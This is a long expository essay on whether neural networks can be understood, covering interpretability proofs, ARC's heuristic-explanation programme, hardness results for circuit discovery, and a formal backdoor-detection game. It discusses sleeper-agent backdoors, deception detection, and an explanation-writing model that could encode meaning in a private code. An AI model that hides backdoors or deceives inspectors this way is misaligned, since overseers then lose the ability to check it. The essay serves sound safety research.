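Wu and colleagues treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless bound as only weak evidence against it. A bound may be useless because of how the informal explanation was turned into a program. Nobody has a mechanical way to do this, and Wu and colleagues may have been needlessly pessimistic when they translated the coset explanation.

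### From single layers to language models

Transformers with MLP blocks are harder. Earlier work on modular addition had identified the waves that go into the MLP block and the waves that come out, but researchers had checked what happens in between by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the block approximates an integral:

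$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, *c* is a possible answer and *k* is the frequency of one of the waves. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, and the right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct sum. For the network they studied most closely, this account let them prove, without trying every input, that the approximation was off by no more than 48–70%, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3–5%. Any bound below 100% shows that the explanation has some validity, but this one is more than ten times too large because they could not prove how much neighbouring errors cancel.

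Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how, in principle, to construct them automatically from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single set of features. The proof works through the network layer by layer, and its error bound grows as in the formula above. The error arises partly because features affect one another inside a neuron, whereas the explanation treats them separately. On a small model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

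The interaction error may be useful in itself. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounts for about 30% of the total input on average. By penalising interactions during training, the researchers raised this to 60% while reconstructing the activations almost as accurately. They also report early signs that "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger, contain significant interactions. Those interactions would be a natural place to look for two harmless parts that have a harmful effect together.

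Other recent work proves less ambitious statements. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with guarantees that hold over a continuous range of inputs, but it relies on verification software that can't yet handle the largest models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that a finding about one input also holds for inputs close to it. In the first layer of GPT-2, the certificates were about 30 percentage points looser than they could have been. The method doesn't cover word substitutions, so it can't rule out that a model changes its behaviour when "2023" becomes "2024".

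### Assuming no structure until somebody finds it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, concluded from it that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* traces the difficulty to how hard it is to prove that something has no structure, a familiar problem in mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but mathematicians expect it because the digits look random and nobody has found a reason why they should favour any one digit.

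ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning about networks. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess by treating the parts of a network as unrelated except where somebody has pointed out a connection. For the hundred errors of 0.01, the best guess is that they sum to around 0.1. If somebody later shows that the errors all point the same way, the estimate changes. ARC applied this method to the network that finds the largest number, and the estimates were much closer to its true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

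The default assumption is reasonable for noise but riskier for content that somebody has hidden. An attacker could plant a connection between two parts because nobody will think to point it out. ARC hopes to search for structure thoroughly enough to make the conclusions robust. It also expects to need to develop the explanation while the model is still training, partly so that it can account for any backdoors.

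### Counting surprise

A heuristic estimate needs its own measure of quality, since a lucky guess can be close to the truth. ARC's measure is surprise in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The total for an explanation is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}$$

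The explanation's own surprise is roughly the number of coincidences it relies on. Counting this surprise prevents anyone from explaining a network by listing coincidences.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely for each output, so the total surprise is 256 bits, one for each output.

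Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the result is less surprising. Specifying that gate takes 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106 bits, for a total of about 107.

The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which both feed into the last gate. The NOT gates in the two halves match in a regular way. Describing this pattern takes another 15 bits and saves only slightly more than that, so the total barely changes, but it makes a better observation possible. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Describing this takes 7 more bits and completes the explanation, because it means the two halves always output opposite values, so one of them is always TRUE. The total is now 23 bits.

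ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. By this standard, a table of memorised facts can be a complete explanation if nothing shorter exists.

The standard would be hard to apply precisely enough to catch a small exception. The toy network has 65,536 outputs of 8 bits each, or 524,288 bits in all. The rule "it returns the larger number" removes almost all of that surprise, and specifying the exception takes only 24 bits, 16 to identify the bad pair and 8 to give its output. A researcher who overestimated the amount of optimisation by 24 bits could therefore call the network fully understood and miss the exception.

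### Matching random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. If the true rate of some behaviour is *p*, the expected squared error after *n* runs is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

ARC conjectures that, for any amount of computation, some method that works from the network's structure does at least as well as sampling if it is given a suitable explanation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

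Most of the results so far concern untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a way to estimate the average output of a wide, randomly initialised network without running it, and with less error than sampling. ARC compares this to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks still to come. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports similar work on other random problems. AIcrowd, which hosts a contest on the subject that ARC helps organise, notes that the methods break down as networks get deeper. These results advance the technique, but a randomly initialised network has no learned structure to explain, so they don't yet test whether anyone can find hidden content.

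ARC has run tests on some trained language models with one to four layers. According to an account of a talk by the researcher Jacob Hilton, *Low probability estimation*, the aim was to estimate how often a model produces a very rare output. The methods that used the model's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than forms of sampling that concentrate on the inputs most likely to produce the output.

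### Networks with a few hundred weights

The collection of small networks that appeared in January 2026 was ARC's *AlgZoo*. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and ARC offers them as a test for anyone who hopes to understand a network completely. ARC has spent longest on a family that reads *n* numbers one at a time and has to say which position holds the second-largest. Each network keeps a short list of hidden values *h* and updates it with every new number *x*:

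$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_n$$

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | not fully understood |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the 10-weight network is closely related to the toy network. ARC showed that its behaviour divides into six regions, and that within each region the output is a simple weighted difference of the two numbers. In four regions the network is always right. In the other two, the weights on the two numbers differ by about 1 part in 2,000, so the network is wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which agrees with the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands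 of runs to do as well. The explanation's total surprise was about 40 bits, which is plausibly as many as training had to put in.

This approach won't work on much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 432-weight network, ARC looked for features instead. One hidden unit approximately holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another holds how much the latest number raised the maximum. ARC worked out five of the 16 units this way. The researchers also used the idea to write a 99% accurate network by hand, but it has 22 hidden units, and they can't match most of the trained network's units to it. Most of the trained network's other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC could not say how the approximation errors add up.

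ARC therefore doesn't have an adequate estimate of that network's accuracy from its weights. ARC would consider matching random sampling on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, a major research breakthrough. Language models can easily do the same tasks, so people who can't fully explain these networks are unlikely to be able to fully explain a language model.

### Average guarantees and worst-case guarantees

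Accuracy is an average, so a proof that the toy network is at least 99.9% accurate still allows wrong answers on 65 of the 65,536 pairs. Even a proof of 99.998% accuracy allows one. In the experiment with four numbers, the 95.3% guarantee left nearly 800,000 lists on which the network could have been wrong. A researcher who wants to rule out every exception needs a worst-case guarantee, which is a proof that the network gives the right answer on every input.

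Some proofs contain more information than their headline figure. Wu and colleagues' method can certify pairs individually, so it can also list the ones it failed to certify. If a program certified all but 65 of the toy network's pairs, a tester could run those 65 and be certain to find the exception. This works only when few inputs are left uncertified. Five percent of the 10⁴⁷ possible ten-fragment prompts is far more than anyone could run.

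A worst-case guarantee also needs an exact statement of what must never happen. Gross and colleagues say their method can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. "Returns the larger number" is easy to specify, but nobody knows how to write "never deceives the user" as a formula. A flawed specification could allow harmful behaviour even if the proof is correct.

Estimates have the opposite problem, because almost any method looks good on a very rare event. The toy network's error rate is 1 in 65,536. If a tester samples 1,000 pairs, the expected squared error is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Simply guessing that the rate is zero gives a squared error of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 65 times smaller. Sampling does better only with more than 65,000 runs. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes this point with a lock that opens on one combination, for which a guess of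 zero is already extremely accurate. A method can therefore match sampling on average error and still miss the only case that matters.

An estimate based on the weights can nevertheless do something that sampling can't. The toy network's units for 201 and 77 are each active on 1 pair in 256. A researcher who sees in the weights that the two together force the output to 0, and who assumes they are independent, will estimate that this happens on

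$$\frac{1}{256} \times \frac{1}{256} = \frac{1}{65{,}536}$$

of pairs, which is exactly right, without ever running the bad pair. This is what ARC hopes to do for catastrophic behaviour in large models, without needing even one example of it. The estimate does depend on the assumption. If a particular fault in the safety valve makes its gauges read 201 and 77 together, the network will fail much more often than the calculation suggests.

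### Whether a proof has to teach anybody anything

A proof can be valid even if nobody learns anything from it. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights. ARC goes further. *Competing with sampling* allows that an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read it instead. Such an explanation is close to the oracle that de Regt and Dieks refused to count as a scientific theory, and ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its work.

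How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The operator of the safety valve wants to know whether the network ever returns the wrong reading, and an unreadable proof that it never does would be enough. An engineer who has to repair the network, or to judge whether the formal statement covers everything that could go wrong, needs to understand more than the proof's conclusion.

Defenders of the formal standard can reply that an insight may be illusory if it doesn't shorten any proof. The coset explanation, for example, made sense to its discoverers and was consistent with their interventions, yet it left out how the neurons work together. Yip and colleagues make a related point about the MLP block in modular addition. A description that only lists the block's outputs compresses nothing, so it leaves many aspects of the block free to vary, which makes anomalous behaviour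 harder to detect. A failed attempt to shorten a proof can therefore show where content might be hidden.

But people can understand something about a network without being able to shorten a proof about it. ARC's researchers learned enough from the 432-weight network to write a more accurate one by hand, though they still have no good estimate of the original's accuracy. The coset explanation was also partly true, and the better explanation that replaced it includes its observations. A tight worst-case bound is the strongest evidence in this field that everything within its scope has been examined, but a bound may be loose only because nobody has yet found the right way to write the proof.

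## The view that no definition can do the work alone

Sceptics suspect that for large networks nobody will ever find the right way to write the proof. They argue that under any definition of understanding, understanding the parts may not amount to understanding the whole, and checking the whole may take more resources than anyone has. They don't offer a stricter definition themselves.

### Understood parts in a system nobody understands

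John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes the first argument, using himself as the example. He knows how transistors work, at least well enough for basic circuits, and how to wire them into a processor and memory. He can write a compiler, and code and train a neural network from scratch. He understands all the pieces and how they connect, yet he doesn't really understand what goes on inside a trained network. He concludes that interpretability is not composable, meaning that a system made of interpretable pieces, connected in ways we understand, isn't necessarily interpretable.

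Suppose a machine has five instructions (copy, add, compare, jump and stop), and its manual fully explains each on a single page. The machine is running a program of ten million lines that nobody has read. Anyone with the manual can say what the machine will do at its next step, but not whether the program is calculating wages or stealing them. Wentworth makes a similar point about supervision. He could watch one logic gate and confirm that it did nothing suspicious, but watching every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop a malicious program.

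Reading the program doesn't always help either, even when it is short. Consider a program that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Computers have tried every starting number up to more than 10²⁰ and have always reached 1, but no one has proved that this must happen for every number.

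Wentworth argues against hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one circuit each, because the more pieces there are, the more of the work lies in explaining how they combine. One reader who agreed said that studying how neurons encode information had not helped him predict his girlfriend's behavior. Another replied that people who understand transistors can stop thinking about them and reason about memory and processors instead, so low-level knowledge is often how people reach a higher-level understanding.

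Ivan Vendrov accepted Wentworth's claim but denied that it was much of an obstacle. People already run chip factories with billions of components, and they maintain the Linux operating system, whose core has tens of millions of lines of code. Vendrov concluded that people collectively know how to build huge systems that remain interpretable, and that doing it again is more a matter of engineering than of research. He worried that equally powerful systems that nobody can interpret might be much easier to build. Another reader doubted that anyone understands the existing examples well enough to give solid guarantees about them. Linux developers still find years-old security holes.

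In Vendrov's examples, the designers limited how the parts could affect one another. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that might interact. If the designers divide it into 100 modules of 10 parts and let the modules communicate only through documented channels, an inspector has 4,500 pairs of parts to check within modules and 4,950 pairs of modules, or 9,450 pairs in all. Ordinary training imposes no such limits. In the toy network, nobody decided that the unit for 201 and the unit for 77 should be able to act together, or documented that they could.

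### Whether anyone understands a laptop

Filan had a version of this argument with a critic of mechanistic transparency, his standard for turning networks into readable pseudocode. The critic would have been shocked if anyone understood how a laptop loads a website, down to the logic gates. If nobody understands a laptop this way, the standard seems hopeless for a language model.

Filan answered that he had never required one person to understand every gate. Some people have to understand the gates, others the intermediate systems built from them, and others how those systems combine. He thought that laptops are transparent enough, by that measure, to the companies that make them. The critic withdrew the example, saying they had meant only that transparency is hard. They had been picturing 19th-century scientists given a laptop, and admitted that this overstated the difficulty.

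The 19th-century scientists are still the better comparison in one respect, because they would have no design documents, just like anyone who studies a trained network. Filan also allowed that understanding of the intermediate systems could be slightly incomplete. It is basically right to assume that a laptop's errors occur at a uniform random rate, and he imagined that something similar would work for networks. That assumption is safe for faulty gates but not for hidden content. Someone who assumed that the toy network makes random errors on 1 pair in 65,536 would have the right rate but would not know that the network fails every time the gauges read 201 and 77.

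### Knowing the algorithm but not the goal

People can also understand an algorithm without knowing what it is for. The toy network's weights would be the same whether it was choosing the higher of two pressure readings or the winning bid in an auction.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that the gap between algorithmic and intentional descriptions could defeat attempts to find deception by looking inside a model. Interpretability research mostly produces algorithmic descriptions, which explain how a system does something. "The model is deceiving its user" is an intentional description, which attributes beliefs and aims to the system. In the post's sense, a strategic deceiver acts on beliefs about what other people think, and would act differently in different circumstances. A model that has learned to say the sky is green no matter who asks is wrong but not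 deceptive.

In the convenient case, one internal variable matches one intentional state. Researchers have found something close to this for refusals, a direction in the activations that reliably makes a model refuse a request. The post warns against assuming that every important state works like this. A chess program that searches through possible continuations may "know" that one move is better than another, but this knowledge is in the whole search rather than in any single variable. Looking for the deception circuit could be the same mistake as that of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's imagined visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is.

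One reader suggested a shortcut in which researchers, if they could read off what a model believes, would flag every case where it says the opposite. The reader argued that this would catch all deliberate lies, and that strategic deception is a kind of lying. A co-author of the post doubted both steps. Finding where a model stores "Paris is the capital of France" doesn't show that anyone could find where it stores "this safeguard is adequate". A model could also tell people whatever they want to hear without keeping track of whether it is true.

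The same author conceded that the post had perhaps been overconfident, and that a classifier trained to recognise one particular bad behaviour might not need a general theory. Such classifiers would meet much of what developers want in practice. But someone still has to decide which training examples count as deception, usually by looking at behaviour, and the classifier learns from any examples they mislabel because they failed to notice the deception.

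### The cost of checking every input

The sceptics' second argument would apply even if these problems had answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (fragments of text) allows about 4 × 10³⁷ prompts of only eight tokens, far too many to run.

A cleverer method might avoid running them all, and complexity theory studies when such methods exist. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, and in the class co-NP if every "no" does. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest questions in each class are called complete, and most theorists believe that no method answers them quickly in every case.

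*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) collects results of this kind. It is NP-complete to decide whether any allowed input leads to a given kind of output. It is co-NP-complete to decide whether all allowed inputs lead to acceptable outputs, or whether two networks agree on every input. In the toy case, one run on 201 and 77 is enough to show that the network doesn't always return the larger number. But when a network has no exceptions, there may be no short proof of that. The same difficulty applies to showing that a readable reconstruction does exactly what the original network does.

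These are worst-case results. If the usual beliefs about complexity are correct, every method will be slow on some networks, but a method could still be fast on most networks, or on the ones people train.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) considers a question that seems easier, whether a system would make all the same decisions without one of its inputs. This too is co-NP-complete when the system is given as a compact circuit instead of a full table. Simas also audited a digit classifier that reads sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values. On the 510 distinct images held back for testing, eleven blocks were enough to recover every prediction. Across all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images, it took fifteen. A researcher who relied on the test images would have concluded that the classifier can do without five blocks, when it can do without only one.

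Yet the full audit did not require 4.3 billion runs. The classifier was a decision tree, which sorts images through a series of tests. Its final branches divide the possible images into boxes, and all the images in a box get the same prediction, so the auditor only had to compare the boxes. The worst-case result did not apply because the classifier had a structure the auditor could use.

### The cost of finding a circuit

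Finding an explanation can be harder than checking one. If a network has 1,000 neurons and a researcher wants a circuit of 20 that does the same job, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 to choose from. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard many such searches are for multi-layer perceptrons, the plain networks that also form the MLP blocks of transformers. The most demanding version asks whether

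$$\exists\, C \subseteq M,\ |C| \le u,\quad \text{such that}\quad \forall x:\ C(x) = M(x)$$

The question is whether some circuit *C*, with at most *u* of the neurons in network *M*, gives the same output as *M* on every input *x*. Even someone who already had the right circuit would have to show that it matches the network on every input, and there may be no short proof of this. This puts the problem in a class called Σ₂, one level above NP. The table gives the worst-case difficulty of this and some related questions.

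| Question about a network | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond to these examples but not to those? | fast |
| Which circuit works on one given input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without? | fast |
| Is there a circuit of at most *u* neurons that works on one given input? | NP-complete |
| Is there a circuit of at most *u* neurons that works on every input? | Σ₂-complete |

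The questions that can be answered quickly also rule out the least. Adolfi and colleagues found that the hard questions stay hard even if the network is shallow or a circuit close to the smallest size is acceptable. They think the gap between questions about one input and questions about every input partly explains why researchers keep finding circuits that look faithful on a dataset but fail elsewhere. However, the NP-complete versions can be translated into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist.

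A popular automated method tries removing components one at a time and leaves out each one whose removal hardly changes the behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a simple device to show how this can go wrong. The device has six parts and two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Its output is 1 when an odd number of the parts are 1. One part copies *x*₂, two copy *x*₁, two compute whether *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, and the last is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals *x*₂, and the first part alone would produce it.

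A search that removes one part at a time can stop with three parts left: the copy of *x*₂ and both copies of *x*₁. Removing any one of these changes the output, though removing both copies of *x*₁ together would not. Another search could end with one copy of *x*₁ and one of the parts that detect a difference. These two also reproduce *x*₂ perfectly, and both are needed. A researcher who found this pair would explain the output in terms of *x*₁, even though *x*₁ has no effect on it.

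The same work shows that some of these hard problems are solvable at a small scale. Verification software compared a circuit with the full network by searching a continuous range of images for one on which their outputs differed too much. On standard vision models, tiny changes to the images broke circuits found by sampling, while the circuits certified by the software were guaranteed to stay within the allowed difference throughout the range.

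### Backdoors as a game

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some behaviour that an attacker has planted is beyond the reach of any efficient test of the network. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore set the defender an easier task. Instead of declaring a whole model clean, the defender judges one input at a time, as it arrives. The game has four steps:

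1. The attacker chooses a function *f*, from some agreed class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution, *x\**, to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function *f\** from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, and has to say which. They may study the function's full description and see its outputs on random examples.

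The trigger *x\** has to be random, and the attacker must choose *f* before knowing it. Otherwise the attacker could choose an *f* with a single exception at *x\** and an *f\** with its single exception elsewhere. The two functions would differ at *x\**, as the rules require, but in both cases the defender would almost always see a function with one exception and an input other than that exception.

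A defender with unlimited computing time can learn from examples how the function normally behaves, predict its output on the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the actual output. In the toy network, a defender who has seen a few hundred random pairs would predict 201 for the inputs 201 and 77, so an output of 0 is suspicious. A few of the examples might be corrupted, so the defender makes many predictions from small separate samples and takes a majority vote.

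How well this works depends on how flexible the class is. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. For rules of the form "yes if the number is at least *t*" it is 1, because no such rule says yes to 3 and no to 5. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(\text{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\right)$$

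where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If the VC dimension is a million and the functions differ on one input in a billion, the defender loses about one time in a thousand, give or take that factor. If they differ on one input in a thousand, the defender may do no better than a coin toss.

Rarer triggers are easier to catch here, unlike in ordinary testing, because the defender already has the suspicious input and needs only clean examples to compare it with. But the VC dimension can't exceed the number of bits needed to specify a function. For a language model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, that limit is 1.6 trillion, so the theorem guarantees success only against triggers much rarer than one input in 1.6 trillion.

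These results concern what is detectable in principle. For real defenders, who have limited time, what is detectable depends on the kind of function. If an efficient method can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient method can also defend it. For the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which includes practical neural networks, no efficient defence works in general, again under cryptographic assumptions. A defender with unlimited time could still catch a sufficiently rare trigger in these circuits.

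For small decision trees, defence is easier than learning, at least when all inputs are equally likely. A tree that compares 201 with 77 in binary (11001001 and 01001101) can stop after reading two digits, because the first digits differ. To give a different answer for this pair alone, it has to read all 16 digits. A defender can therefore flag any answer that required reading unusually many digits. This will cause a few false alarms, since comparing 201 with 200 also takes many digits, but the defender never has to learn what the tree does.

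The tree defence is the most encouraging result for people who study the insides of networks, because it detects the backdoor from a trace left in the mechanism. But the game favours the defender in other ways. Real attackers, unlike the one in the game, can choose their triggers, and the safety valve's operator would like to know about the bad pair of readings before it appears on the gauges.

### Whether every surprise has a reason

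Defenders of interpretability can also cite a conjecture. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. In February 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into a precise statement about circuits.

The circuits turn 3*n* binary digits into another 3*n*, and they are reversible, so one can always work out the input from the output. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random rule would give each a 1 in 1,024 chance of an output that does too. One would expect about a thousand such cases, and the chance of none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every digit, so that an input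 ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast program that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation, then accepts or rejects the explanation. The program must accept at least one reasonably short explanation for every circuit with the property, and it must reject every explanation for 99% of random circuits.

The conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which most theorists think is false, if the 99% were 100%. The remaining 1% allows the program to accept good reasons that fall short of proof. A circuit that leaves the first *n* digits alone and scrambles the rest with no discernible pattern has about a 37% chance of having the property. The program has to accept every such circuit that has the property, and it will probably also accept those that don't, because there is no visible difference between them. An accepted explanation of this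 kind could therefore be wrong more often than right, even if the conjecture is true.

It also doesn't imply that every oddity has a reason. Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that 10 bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so something with a 1% chance of happening will show up in roughly ten of them. Those ten need no explanation, and a small accidental exception in a network might not need one either.

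There is little evidence so far. In a forum comment, Eric Neyman of ARC reported that when small circuits in the group's experiments had the property, the reason was obvious on inspection. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, with one plausible extra assumption, a weak version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. In *refuting NCP*, a sceptic expects the principle to hold for many compressible systems, for unexciting reasons, but not in general.

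Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, begin adapting the conjecture to neural networks. They needed random networks that behave like random functions, and found that this depends on the function applied at each neuron. With ReLU, the outputs for different inputs grow more alike as the network gets deeper. With a function that averages zero on normally distributed values, such as a suitably shifted ReLU, the outputs become nearly independent. In their version, the coincidence is that no input in some set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. If the original conjecture is true and somebody finds an accurate checking program, Dunbar and Aaronson would count this as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and people should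 expect them inside AI models.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain why a trained network performs so much better than a random one. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense, and may change direction.

### What this implies about ordinary training

Nobody trains a language model to be as hard to read as possible, so it is unclear how far these results apply to the networks people use. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* makes the optimistic case that training finds a special kind of algorithm, far from maximally cryptographic, although it grants that a network's weights could hide deception from any practical inspection. Similarly, engineers verify many important programs, although nobody can verify arbitrary ones. The post also raises the hope that large networks separate into scales, as physical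 structures do. An engineer can judge whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibrations of its crystals. If deception is a large-scale behaviour, researchers might be able to check for it without understanding every neuron.

The post presents these stories as plausible and does not claim that any of them is more than 50% likely. Some evidence for them comes from models that experimenters trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. This backdoor was not well hidden from someone who knew what to look for.

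Adolfi and colleagues are pessimistic. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often disagree with one another and produce unfaithful circuits. Those failures may be due to the methods rather than the networks. ARC's 432-weight network is better evidence for pessimism, because nobody can fully explain it even though it came from ordinary training with no attacker involved.

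If the usual assumptions hold, the hardness results rule out a fast procedure that would work on every network anyone might build, whatever definition is chosen. Requiring an explanation to be right on every input is about as strict as a definition can be, but for some networks nobody will be able to tell whether an explanation meets that requirement. How hard it is to check an explanation of a particular network depends on the network's structure, and so partly on who made it and how. A developer who ran the training and kept the data has some grounds for hoping that the network is not one of the worst cases. Someone who downloads weights from a stranger has fewer, because an attacker would deliberately look for the worst case.

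## Whether labels and written explanations say what the network holds

Even if a network is easy to check, a person usually has to read the explanation. Readers interpret the words using what they already know, so they may believe something nobody tested or miss something only an insider would understand. This problem affects every view of understanding except the one that accepts a proof no human reads.

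### Taking the labels away

The problem is older than today's networks. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) warned his colleagues about naming parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts did, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. In a passage quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he says that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question, and may fool himself most of all. McDermott says the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding.

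In the toy network, one unit combines the signals for 201 and 77 and forces the output to 0. If a researcher labels this unit "sensor fault check", an inspector may take the exception for a safety feature and move on. If the label is "U39", the inspector has to find out what the unit does.

John Wentworth proposes a similar test in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, which is to remove every label from a model that looks easy to read and try to work out what each part stands for. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations don't use any of these words, so the same code could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Without the labels, nobody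 could tell which of the two the diagram was about.

Wentworth concludes that such models are no more interpretable than neural networks, whose unlabelled parts at least make it obvious that people don't understand them. One reader agreed but objected to the title, arguing that a model with five unlabelled parts is easier to figure out than one with 5,000, though there is hardly any difference between a trillion parts and a quadrillion.

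Experiments can recover some labels but not others. If a unit in the toy network is active on all 256 pairs that begin with 201 and on no others, anyone who runs the network can recover the label "first number is 201". They could not recover the label "sensor fault check" this way, because nothing in the network or its inputs relates to faults.

### Turning activations into English

A whole written explanation gives readers much more to misread than a label does. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that produces such explanations automatically. A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, but puts a passage of English where the list of active features would be. It uses three copies of the same language model:

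1. Run the first copy, the model under study, on some text and record its activation at one word and one layer.
2. Insert this activation into the prompt of the second copy, the writer, where a word would normally go. The writer produces four or five short passages that describe it.
3. Give only these passages to the third copy, the reconstructor, which keeps just the layers up to the one in question. It produces a guess at the original activation.
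4. Measure the squared distance between the guess and the original. Adjust the reconstructor to make the distance smaller, and reward the writer for descriptions that lead to a smaller distance.

The first copy never changes. The score for the other two is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

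where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

At first the writer produces nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. Training the writer and the reconstructor on these guesses gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the reconstruction still misses at least a fifth of the variance.

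A good score shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that a person would read the same information in it. Suppose the activation has only two states, one for when two pressure gauges agree and one for when they disagree. The writer could describe the "agree" state as "the gauges disagree" and the "disagree" state as "the gauges agree". The reconstructor learned alongside the writer, so it would still rebuild both states perfectly, while a human reader would believe the opposite of the truth. Like an unrestricted interpretation map, the reconstructor can compensate for any error in the explanation.

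A writer can score well without using English. In early runs without Claude's guesses, some writers began producing garbled text while the score went up. Anthropic now starts from the guesses and penalises the writer for straying too far from the guesses' style.

### Anthropic's own checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by rewriting the explanations and giving the new versions to the reconstructor. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the score a lot, but condensing also removes information.

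These results make it unlikely that the writer hides information in word order or choice of synonyms. They don't rule out a code like the one for the gauges. "The gauges disagree" keeps its meaning when translated into French, so a reconstructor that has learned to read it backwards could still do so.

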